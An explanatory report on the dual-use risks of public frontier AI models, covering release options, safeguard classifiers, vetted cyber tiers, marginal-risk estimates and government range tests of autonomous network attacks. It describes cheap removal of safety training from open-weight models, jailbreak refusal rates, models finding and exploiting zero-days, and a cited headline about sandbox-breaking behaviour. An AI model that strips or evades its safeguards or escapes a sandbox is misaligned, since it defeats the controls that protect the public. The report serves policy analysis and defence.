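# Dual-use risks of public frontier AI models, and the power that comes from controlling access to them

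## What makes an AI model dual-use, and what does it mean to release one?

A dual-use capability is one that serves both legitimate civilian work and attack, warfare or crime. Governments have long applied the term to goods with both civilian and military buyers, such as sensors, lasers and avionics, and a group of states coordinates export controls on them through the Wassenaar Arrangement. The term has since spread to frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude. People use these models to write software, study for exams and search the scientific literature, and some of the same skills help a person break into a computer network or work on a dangerous pathogen. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, says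 that Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, treats advanced models as potential dual-use tools, like the goods covered by the Wassenaar Arrangement.

The comparison has limits because a model is a computer file, while a precision milling machine or a drum of a toxic precursor is a physical object with a fairly short list of uses. The seller of a physical object can ask where it is going, an inspector can find it on a factory floor, and an exporter who ships one has one fewer. A model can handle thousands of unrelated tasks, isn't used up by use, and costs almost nothing to copy. A student with a homework question, an engineer securing a hospital's network and a criminal trying to break into that network can all use the same file. Their uses differ in the requests they type and in any checks between the request and the answer.

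Defenders and attackers often send a model the same request. Suppose someone pastes in a few hundred lines of a program and asks the model to find any flaw that would let an outsider take control of it, along with an input that triggers the flaw. The program's maintainer would ask for this because a triggering input proves that the flaw is real and later shows whether the repair works. An intruder would ask for it because the triggering input is a good part of an attack. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code". The model can't verify that the code belongs to the user, and having the code proves little because a great deal of software is public. OpenAI admits that restrictions built on such requests have hindered honest security work. In April 2026 it concluded that risk depends on the user and the level of access as well as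 on the model. That conclusion suits a company that sells access, but the ambiguity behind it is real.

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes two ways in which AI is dual-use. People can use a system as it stands for good or bad ends, and they can modify a system designed only for good ends so that it serves bad ones. A developer therefore has to consider both how people will use a model and how they could modify it.

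Much of this trouble would go away if developers could remove the harmful knowledge and release the rest. Early attempts were crude. Shevlane recounts how Microsoft researchers, worried that their chatbot DialoGPT produced offensive text, published the model without the last piece of code it needed to generate text. Users could not get replies from it unless they found substitute code online, which gave them the full chatbot. Shevlane argued that no amount of disclosure of practical know-how lets people achieve only the beneficial ends. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (July 2026) describes a more precise method, which separates sensitive subjects during training so that a developer could give different users different variants of the model. One test isolated virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp from a general core of web text, code and scientific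 papers. The largest model in the experiments had 5 billion parameters, or weights, which is small for a frontier developer. Without such a method, a developer must either accept the misuse or forgo the benefits. This choice has been known as the dual-use dilemma since Miller and Selgelid wrote about it in 2007.

### Weights, hosting and safeguards

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts to improve the model's output. A large model has billions of them. To answer a request, a computer turns the text into numbers, runs them through a long series of calculations with the weights, and produces the reply a fragment at a time. Anyone with the weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model or train it further to change how it behaves.

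Shevlane's central observation was that weights are both information, which people can copy and inspect, and a tool, which people can operate. A developer can hand over the information, or it can keep the information and let people use the tool within limits. Developers usually do the second through hosted access, where the weights stay on computers under the developer's control. Users reach the model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests and receive replies.

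Because every request passes through those computers, the developer can add safeguards, which are measures that block or limit harmful use. The developer trains the model itself to refuse plainly malicious requests, such as one to steal passwords. Other safeguards are outside the model. A classifier is a separate program that judges a request or a draft answer and can block it. The developer can also check who holds an account, cap the number of queries and shut out users who break the rules. Shevlane called all of these use controls, and pointed out that they need to be backed by controls on modification and reproduction so that nobody can remove them. The closest older parallel in Shevlane's chapter is a laboratory that prints DNA to order, keeping its machine and screening what customers ask it to make.

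Anthropic's strongest product shows how much depends on the safeguards. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) says that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is available to all users, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. When a Fable classifier blocks a request, an older model answers instead, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026). The classifiers block penetration testing, in which clients hire security firms to attempt a break-in, and most biology research. Anthropic counted about 55% fewer blocks in early testing than with the previous version and says that protection is as robust as before. Both claims are the company's own, and the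 number of blocks alone doesn't show how many of the blocked users meant harm.

### From internal use to open weights

Until about 2019, developers mostly either published a language model or didn't. That year OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, smallest first, while it and outside partners studied the possible harms. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) reviewed five years of such decisions and sorted them into six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, API, downloadable, and fully open, where the training data and other components come with the model. Developers also had to choose whether access would be gated or public. Leading companies have since largely settled on hosting their models, and most of their difficult decisions are now about how to gate access. The options are listed below in order of widening access.

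| Option | Who can use the model | Who can see the use | Can the developer undo the release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The developer's staff and any evaluators it admits | The developer; evaluators as far as their access goes | There is nothing to recall, unless someone steals the weights |
| Selected partners | Organisations that the developer or a government picks | The developer; each partner for its own staff | Yes, by closing the partner's access |
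| Vetted tiers | Applicants who pass a check, with stronger capabilities at higher tiers | The developer, which also knows who the user is | Yes, user by user or tier by tier |
| General availability with safeguards | Any paying or registered user | The developer, through logs and classifiers | Yes for future use; answers already given stay out |
| Open weights | Anyone with the file and a suitable computer | Whoever runs that copy | No |

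A developer can still use a model that it keeps internal, and outsiders may not know that the model exists. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports that at the end of November 2026 Anthropic was keeping some models internal because its safeguards against misuse were not strong enough. Outsiders' access depends on what they negotiate. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a first round of agreements that OpenAI signed under political pressure, one of which gives the evaluator Apollo Research access to selected models, including some unreleased ones. Keeping a model internal is the most closed option, but theft of its weights would make it the most open. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks,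 mainly to secure its weights and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits human intentions. The company said that no security incident caused the delay.

Developers choose their selected partners, while people apply to join vetted tiers, such as OpenAI's scheme for security professionals. In that scheme, a higher level of verification unlocks a more capable or more permissive model, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Neither arrangement fully controls who uses the model, since Solaiman noted that approved users can share passwords or screens and that a developer cannot fully monitor this. Limiting access to a small group also prevents outsiders from measuring the results. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that if only a few organisations hold a model that finds software flaws, the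 public cannot tell whether it has reduced the total work of security or merely moved that work onto the people who maintain the software.

A model can move quickly from one release option to another. Anthropic first judged that no existing safeguards were sufficient for its Mythos-class model and let only a handful of organisations use it. Less than three months later, it released a safeguarded version for general use, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Within days of that launch, in June 2026, Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline to comply with a Trump administration directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. O'Brien reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) that about two weeks later the government let Mythos 5 return to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure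 providers.

So a developer can only partly reverse a hosted release. Withdrawing the model stops future requests, but it doesn't take back the answers already given. Someone may already know of a flaw the model found, and a rival may have used the model's answers to train its own, a practice called distillation. Shevlane suggested that limits on queries make distillation harder.

Developers can see how customers use hosted models, which reduces those customers' privacy. When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it required customers to let it keep traffic from both models for 30 days for safety monitoring. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned corporate buyers that such monitoring is now closely linked to potential government visibility. By September, Anthropic was offering business users new privacy safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models,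 cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

The host of an AI model can monitor use, slow it down, revoke access, patch the safeguards or retire the model, but if the weights are open, it can do none of this to a copy that someone has downloaded (Toh and Jain, 2026, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*). The holder of a copy can also undo the safety training. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers did so to Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. A safety test of the original is therefore little guide to how altered versions behave. Other researchers have removed such training from a closed model through the developer's own customisation service, but there the developer can notice and cut them off. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the developers' choice of safeguards, and the testing behind it,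 determines whether anyone can use a model for a cyberattack or to make a biological weapon. This is a fair description of hosted models but at best half true of open weights, because the last person to alter a copy decides which safeguards remain.

A leak makes a model's weights public, just as a deliberate release does. In 2022, Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion first as a hosted service and later as a download, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version appeared.

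Toh and Jain oppose open weights at the frontier but acknowledge their benefits: private use on one's own machines, adaptation to neglected languages, reproducible research, independent audits, and less dependence on a few suppliers. Even when a model's weights are published, not everyone can use them, because large models need expensive hardware, which is a bigger obstacle for a student than for a well-funded attacker. *Beyond Release* (2025) therefore separates release from access, which also depends on resources, ease of use, and whether the model is useful for the task.

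The leading developers now combine several of these options. The new top models released by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Chinese company Alibaba in November 2026 were all hosted, with closed weights, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup of the vendors' own announcements. Most were on general sale, but Mythos 5.2 was reserved mainly for verified organisations. Toh and Jain report that Nvidia, Meta and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face favour open weights.

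### Misuse and concentrated power

If many people can use a capable model, some will use it to do harm, and the developer will not recognise all of them in time. Restricting access gives the few who have it an advantage over everyone else, and gives a greater one to whoever chooses them. Solaiman put this tension at the centre of every release decision, and observed that access controls that work well against misuse still leave critical decisions with the organisation that runs them. A developer that can cut off a criminal can also cut off a competitor or a foreign hospital, and the logs that help it detect an attack also record what a customer's engineers are working on.

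Shevlane took seriously the concern that controlling access to models centralises power, but doubted that giving everyone the models would solve the problem. People who download a model can use it as they like, but they gain no say over how anyone else uses it. Wide availability may even favour those who are already powerful. Handcuffs are easy to buy, but the power to arrest stays with the police, and an employee cannot turn a workplace surveillance system on the boss. Shevlane proposed that governments or civil society bodies set the rules for decisions about access.

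The argument undervalues how much a freedom matters to someone who fears losing access. A ministry or hospital with its own copy of a model needs nobody's permission to keep running it next year. If outside rules let a government decide who may use a model, the government holds that power instead of the developer. O'Brien reported that in June 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers approved by the Trump administration. The company complied but said it did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default.

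## Do military and cyber capabilities reach the public through consumer AI products?

A government that asks to approve a model's first customers is treating the model as something close to a military good. A common suspicion goes further and holds that ordinary chatbots are civilian editions of tools made for armies and intelligence agencies. Set out as an argument, it runs like this:

1. Developers build these capabilities for military or cyber purposes.
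2. The same weights, or the same training methods, go into the products they sell to everyone.
3. Safeguards in the public products hide the capabilities without removing them.

If these claims are all true, anyone with a subscription could gain a military capability if a single safeguard failed. The claims about weights and safeguards hold up well for the leading models of 2026, but the claim about purpose is mostly wrong, at least for cyber, where the evidence is best. This matters because where a model's skill comes from determines which policies could keep it from the public.

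### Where the cyber skill came from

The main test case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and gave only to selected partners. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported that the model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it, and an exploit is code that uses a flaw to make a program do something its owner never allowed. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, wrote that the company had not explicitly trained the model to find or exploit flaws. They attributed these abilities to general gains in code, reasoning and autonomy, which they said also made the model better at repairing flaws. Anthropic gave the same explanation in *Project Glasswing* (2026), its announcement of the partner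 scheme.

Finding a security flaw takes much the same reasoning as tracking down the cause of a crash. Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code in an isolated container and asked the model, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, picked out a possible flaw, ran the program to check, and tried again. Among the flaws it found was a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, a library that nearly every major video service uses. FFmpeg can divide a video frame into slices, and it keeps a table of which slice each block of pixels belongs to. A table entry can hold a number up to 65,535, and the programmers had used that top value to mark blocks not yet assigned to a slice. The slice counter had no such limit. If a frame has 65,536 slices, one slice's number matches the marker. The decoder then treats a nonexistent neighbouring block as real and writes outside its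 memory. Ordinary videos use only a handful of slices, so the error did no harm and nobody noticed it.

Turning a flaw into a working attack takes more specialised skill, so this ability is harder to explain as a by-product. Anthropic's earlier model Opus 4.6 turned a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. A month before, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. The jump seems to have surprised the model's developers, which is some evidence that they hadn't been aiming for it.

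Anthropic still has an interest in this account, because it clears the company of having set out to build a weapon. "Not explicitly trained" also doesn't rule out that the model learned about attacks from its general training data. Anthropic describes that data as a mix of public web pages, other datasets and text generated by models, and the public web includes many write-ups of attacks. Outsiders can't check how much of that material was included or how much it mattered.

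OpenAI, a competitor, did try to build a specialist, and its results are better evidence. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained its general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, further to find zero-days and build chains of exploits, and called the result GPT-5.6-Cyber. The specialist beat Sol on ExploitGym, a test of turning known flaws into working exploits, and on an internal test of finding new flaws. Sol did better within the standard limit of 300 turns on ExploitBench, a harder test built on flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Sol also won on a test that includes marks for the written report, which OpenAI attributed to the specialist's shorter reports. If deliberate cyber training were the main source of the skill, the specialist should have won clearly on every test. Most of the skill therefore seems to come from general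 training, though the comparison doesn't prove this because OpenAI hasn't said how much security work went into Sol's own training.

There are two accounts of how capabilities move between defence and the market. In the spillover account, governments pay for research and the results end up in civilian goods. This account has some basis even for AI models. In 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a contest for automated systems that attack and repair software. David Brumley, whose company built the winning system, is now one of the two creators of ExploitBench, so people and ideas have moved from defence research into the testing of commercial models. In the by-product account, companies improve their models' coding and reasoning for paying customers, which also improves the models' cyber skills, and armies and intelligence agencies then buy the models and adapt them.

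The evidence from 2026 favours the view that AI models gain cyberattack skill as a by-product of getting better at coding. Barring AI companies from defence work would therefore do little to keep that skill out of consumer products, because the next model sold to programmers would have it anyway. To keep it from the public, a developer would have to hold back general coding ability, find a way to remove only the attack skill, or catch dangerous requests as they arrive.

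### One model, two levels of safeguards

Anthropic chose to screen requests. The first Fable and Mythos, released on 9 June 2026, already shared one set of weights, with a different level of safeguards for each. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the classifiers on Fable 5 flag requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts at distillation, and work on building rival frontier models.

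The cyber safeguard first screens all traffic with a probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activations (the numbers that pass through the model as it works on a request). The probe sends anything suspicious to a second language model, and the results from both determine whether to block the conversation. Anthropic's apps fall back to Opus 4.8 automatically and tell the user which model answered, but the main API does not fall back automatically by default.

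Anthropic's tests indicate how much the safeguard holds back. In its Firefox test, Mythos 5 with safeguards off produced a full working exploit in 88.4% of 250 trials. Opus 4.8 did so in 8.8%, which is roughly the rate a Fable user would get. On ExploitBench, Fable's classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts. So the capability is present in the public product's weights, and how much of it a user can access depends on the classifiers.

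On ExploitBench, however, the classifier flagged tasks only after 27 turns on average, so the stronger model works on a task for some time before it is blocked. The fallback model has also improved. Opus 4.8's 8.8% is far below Mythos's result, but Opus 4.6 had almost never succeeded a few months earlier. The public therefore gained some attack capability even though the classifier still restricted the strongest. Anthropic has since released newer Opus models, but the latest version of Fable still passes blocked cyber requests to Opus 4.8. The company seems to have stopped the public's gain from growing with each release.

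Anthropic also treats the shared model as able to help make known chemical and biological weapons. It judged that the model falls short of the threshold for novel ones, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

OpenAI trains more of the restraint into the model itself. In August 2026 it measured how often its models would answer advanced requests, such as one to build a chain of exploits or bypass a login. OpenAI reported these rates:

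| Model and access | Advanced cyber requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, as sold to the public | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue, a vetted tier without the outer safeguards | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, the previous specialist model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber through Daybreak Red, the tier for specialist models | 95.0% |

Removing the outer safeguards had almost no effect on how often Sol answered these requests, while further training had a very large effect, so the refusals were in Sol's weights. The figures count how often a model answered, not how often the answer worked. But Sol's strong scores on exploit tests suggest that it already had the skill before the further training. A Daybreak Blue customer uses the same Sol as the public, while a Daybreak Red customer uses weights that OpenAI has altered.

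Whether the capability has reached the public therefore depends on whether that means access to the model or to the exploit. A subscriber can send requests to a model that could write the exploit, but will get the exploit only if the safeguards fail. Anthropic says its cyber safeguards are extremely difficult, but not impossible, to break. OpenAI tested its models against jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into answering requests it would normally refuse. Sol refused 59% of the requests, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5%. A request that gets past the model's refusals still has to get past the classifiers. Both companies evaluated their own safeguards.

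### What government versions change

Any military capability that developers add to commercial models would most likely appear in the government versions. According to public descriptions, those versions differ mainly in refusing less and in where they run. Anthropic announced Claude Gov, its models for US national security agencies, in June 2025. It said the models refuse less when handling classified material and better understand intelligence and defence documents, languages that matter to the agencies, and cybersecurity data. Anthropic included no test scores in the announcement, so outsiders can't tell how large these improvements are. OpenAI's ChatGPT Gov, from January 2025, was largely the commercial product in a form that agencies could run in their own cloud accounts. Later that year OpenAI also offered custom models for national security on a limited basis, but said little about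 what was in them.

OpenAI's cyber models are a separate line, open to approved companies and individuals as well as governments, and they have moved from being mainly more permissive towards being more skilled. OpenAI said it trained the first preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to beat the ordinary GPT-5.5 on every test. The security newsletter CyberMaterial reported that a fuller version, released in June 2026, had a success rate of 39.5% on ExploitGym, up from 25.95% for the preview, and 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known flaws, up from 81.8%. Some of that rise could come from fewer refusals, since a model scores nothing on a task it declines.

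OpenAI says explicitly that it trained GPT-5.6-Cyber for added cyber ability. Its researchers used the model to find two previously unknown flaws in V8 that an attacker could chain together, and more than 400 flaws in the core of one popular operating system that could give users privileges they shouldn't have. This case best fits the claim that companies build capabilities for cyber purposes. But OpenAI added the specialist training to a general commercial model and kept the result from the public, which is the reverse of what the spillover argument describes.

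Military capabilities also depend on much that lies outside any model. An intelligence agency has classified documents, intercepted messages and satellite images, which it uses on closed networks. An air force has sensors, target lists and software that connects a decision to a missile. A consumer subscription includes none of these, even if it runs the same model an officer uses. A cyber operation likewise depends on something outside the model, because it needs a way into the target. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 before release and judged it able to attack small, weakly defended company networks once it was inside.

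The separation could weaken if a developer trained a model on classified material, because the weights might retain some of it. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has described doing this for a model it also sells to the public.

### From restricted to public release

During 2026 the wait between a restricted release and a public one ranged from about two months to a few days.

| Model | Restricted release | Public release | Interval | What the public version could do | What it could not do |
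|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, followed by Claude Fable 5 | 7 April, selected partners | 9 June | 63 days | General work at close to Mythos 5's level; cyber help at the level of Opus 4.8 | Exploit work with the stronger model; flagged biology requests |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June, a small group of partners known to the US government | 9 July | 13 days | Code review, debugging, patching and some vulnerability research | Nearly all advanced requests, such as building chains of exploits |
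| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September, organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak programme | September, paying users | Days | Secure code review and patching | Proof-of-concept exploits and other advanced cyber work |

The intervals measure different things. Mythos Preview never went on general sale. Anthropic said at the start that it had no plans to sell it that way, and it meant to test new safeguards on a less risky Opus model first. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reports that access to Mythos Preview grew from 11 launch partners and about 40 other organisations to more than 200 companies and governments. The 63 days therefore run from Mythos Preview to a slightly stronger successor, and they cover the time Anthropic took to build classifiers it trusted. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, told Axios that the company was being deliberately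 conservative and that Fable would refuse some legitimate security work. A government directive took Fable 5 offline within days, so its launch date does not mark the start of unbroken public access.

GPT-5.6 Sol's 13 days of limited access had more to do with politics. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company had planned a broad release but began with a small group because the government asked it to. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol had found flaws and some building blocks of an exploit, but it had not built a complete attack on its own. On ExploitBench, though, OpenAI said Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview and used about a third as many output tokens (the fragments of text a model produces). So 93 days after Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general sale, the public could use a model that had safeguards and a similar score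 on one demanding test.

Sceptics would put the date even earlier. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes their argument that the publicly available GPT-5.5 already matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, and that no catastrophe followed its launch. But the comparison depends heavily on the test. On ExploitBench, which breaks an attack into 16 steps, GPT-5.5 completed an average of 4.44 steps and Mythos Preview 9.90 when Anthropic ran them with safeguards off. The AI Security Institute also found that Mythos Preview improved on earlier models, in a field where progress was already rapid.

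On 22 May, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, by Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), predicted that models at the level of Mythos would become widely available within 6 to 12 months. Fable 5 went on sale 18 days later, so the public could use a model with Mythos's weights far sooner than that. But the paper was about how much expertise an attacker would still need, so by "widely available" it meant that anyone could use the models' skill at developing exploits. Fable's launch didn't fulfil that prediction, because the classifiers blocked this use.

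With Astra, the general model and its cyber skill were separated more openly. A model crosses the "Critical" cyber threshold in OpenAI's internal rules if it can either find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra was the first model the company placed at this level. In expert-led tests, Astra built a complete attack that ran commands on the computer when a hardened browser opened a web file.

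OpenAI began releasing the model two days after announcing that finding. Daybreak organisations got it first, and paying ChatGPT users were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the public version can review code for security and write patches, but refuses to write a proof-of-concept exploit, which is code that demonstrates a flaw is real. The model is even more cautious with users OpenAI has flagged as potentially high risk, according to the company's *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI gave the advanced capabilities to a small group of testers, with vetted defenders to follow, and announced no date for offering them to everyone.

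Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, reported that OpenAI admitted the limits would also stop some businesses and agencies from finding their own weaknesses. The safeguards can also interrupt long tasks unrelated to security.

By October, Anthropic had extended the two-level arrangement beyond Fable and Mythos by offering vetted security professionals its Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 models with fewer blocks, in three tiers of access. As a result, buyers can no longer tell from a model's name how much of its cyber skill they will get.

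### Two precedents: GPS and EternalBlue

The Global Positioning System is the standard example of a military technology that reached consumers in a weakened form. The US military built it and, under a policy called Selective Availability, added error to the civilian signal, which limited ordinary receivers to an accuracy of about 100 metres. Military receivers could remove the error. President Clinton ended the policy in May 2000, and civilian accuracy improved about tenfold overnight.

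This arrangement resembles Fable and Mythos in that one system offers two grades of service, and the operator can change the public grade at will. Users of the weaker grade also looked for ways around its limits. Surveyors and sailors used ground stations that broadcast corrections. The US Coast Guard ran some of these stations, so one part of the government was correcting an error that another part had added. The military itself switched the error off during the Gulf War of 1990–91 because many of its troops were carrying civilian receivers.

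The comparison with GPS fails in three ways. GPS was a military project from the start, whereas Mythos Preview came out of general commercial training. Selective Availability gave every civilian the same error, whether they were hiking or guiding a missile, but a classifier has to distinguish between requests, and it sometimes blocks harmless ones and allows harmful ones. The government also controlled the limit on GPS, while a company controls the limit on Fable.

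EternalBlue is a closer match for the fear of a state weapon in public hands. The US National Security Agency built this exploit for a flaw in Windows file sharing and kept the flaw secret from Microsoft for years. Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit in April. In May the WannaCry attack used it to lock computers around the world, including many in English hospitals that had not installed the patch. The NotPetya attack followed in June.

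But EternalBlue reached the public through a leak, not a consumer product. It was also a finished tool for one flaw, so patched computers were safe from it. A model that can find flaws and write exploits can look for another flaw once one is patched.

A developer's private records of unpatched flaws are a better parallel to EternalBlue. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the model had found thousands of serious flaws, and software maintainers had yet to patch more than 99% of them. Unlike the National Security Agency, Anthropic was reporting the flaws so that maintainers could fix them. Until they did, the company held a large stock of unpatched flaws, with working exploits for some of them, and a thief who took it would not have needed the model.

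## How much does a public model add to what an attacker could already do?

The marginal risk of releasing a model is the harm that the release adds beyond what people could do with the tools they already had. Criminals and spies broke into networks long before chatbots could help them, and the WannaCry attack needed no AI, so we can't tell how much harm a model's release will cause just from its ability to write an exploit. Someone who could already hire a skilled accomplice, download a ready-made tool or ask an older model may gain very little from a new one.

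Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, based a method of risk assessment on this idea. They wrote it for open-weight models, but it works for any release. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, lists its six steps. An analyst specifies who might attack and how, describes the risk that exists without the model, and describes the existing defences. The analyst then gives evidence of what the release would add, estimates how hard the addition would be to defend against, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. When Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to earlier work on cyberattacks, bioweapons and other misuse, they found the research insufficient to establish the marginal risk. Some of the disagreement arose because researchers had covered different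 steps under different assumptions. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't systematically compare a model with existing tools and rival models.

In an experiment, uplift is the measured gain in a person's success at a task when a model helps. Developers also use the word more loosely. At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic used it for help towards serious harm that a malicious person couldn't have got from other sources. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), its threat investigators use it for how much more harm someone caused with AI than they would have without it, and look at speed, scale and depth. A model that does a well-known job ten times faster gives no uplift under the launch definition but a lot under the investigators' definition.

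### Attempts, success and damage

A simple way to break the question down is to treat expected harm as a product:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage when it does

Write N for the attempts, p for the chance of success and D for the damage. If 0 marks the world without the model and 1 the world with it, then

marginal risk = (N₁ × p₁ × D₁) − (N₀ × p₀ × D₀)

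The numbers below are invented, but they show how the factors interact.

| Case | Attempts | Chance of success | Damage per success | Expected harm | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 100 | 5% | $1.0m | $5.0m | – |
| Attempts get cheaper | 200 | 5% | $1.0m | $10.0m | $5.0m |
| Attackers get more skilled | 100 | 7% | $1.0m | $7.0m | $2.0m |
| Each success does more damage | 100 | 5% | $1.5m | $7.5m | $2.5m |
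| All three changes | 200 | 7% | $1.5m | $21.0m | $16.0m |
| Many unskilled newcomers | 300 | 4% | $1.0m | $12.0m | $7.0m |

Made one at a time, the three changes add $9.5 million in total, but together they add $16 million because their effects multiply. In the last row, the average attempt is less likely to succeed than before, yet expected harm more than doubles. So a lower success rate doesn't prove that a model is harmless.

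A model can raise each factor without changing the others. It raises the number of attempts if it cuts the money or working hours each one takes. It raises the chance of success if it supplies a skill the attacker lacks or catches a mistake. It raises the damage if it lets an intruder do more after getting in. One criminal group that Anthropic investigated broke into a single software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Defenders can use the same models to lower any of the three factors.

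The answer also depends on the baseline, which changes as new models are released. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were nearly level on the UK government's tests, so a general release of Mythos Preview would have added less once GPT-5.5 was on sale. That argument is fair for any single release but misleading when every developer uses it. If ten releases each raise expected harm by 10% over the one before, they multiply it by about 2.6 in total, even though each increase looks small. The comparison can also become outdated, because users may later find a way past a model's safeguards or, if they have the weights, train it further.

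### Attacks on simulated networks

The best public evidence on what models can do in a cyberattack comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which builds simulated company networks, called ranges, and directs models to attack them. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines, and attacking it involves 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish.

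Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the full simulation, finishing it in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Opus 4.6, completed 16. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10 (AISI had first reported 2). The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol later took the lead, ahead of Mythos 5, and that both came close to completing the full simulation.

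Ten attempts is a small sample. At the usual 95% confidence level, 3 successes in 10 are compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, and 6 in 10 with a rate of about 26% to 88%. The rise from 3 to 6 is therefore weak evidence on its own that the later Mythos Preview was better. Stronger evidence is that it also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, when no model had finished that range before.

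AISI measures the pace of change with a larger set of shorter tasks. It estimates how long each would take a human expert, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length for the best models was doubling every 8 months, which is growth of about 2.8 times a year. By February 2026, it had cut the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, or about 5.9 times a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were then above both trends, and AISI said it was unclear whether they were part of a new, faster one.

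The direction of change is much better established than the exact rate. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and few people have been timed on those six. The two newest models solved nearly all of them, so the test can barely measure how capable such models are. AISI caps how much text a model may process on each task, which keeps the results comparable but understates what a patient attacker could get.

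Both early ranges are easier to attack than a well-run network. The model starts with access that a real attacker would first have to gain, nobody is watching for intruders, and the model is not penalized for setting off an alarm. The last two differences could matter a great deal in a long attack. If defenders had a 5% chance of catching and ejecting the intruder at each of 32 steps, an attacker who otherwise never failed would reach the end only 19% of the time.

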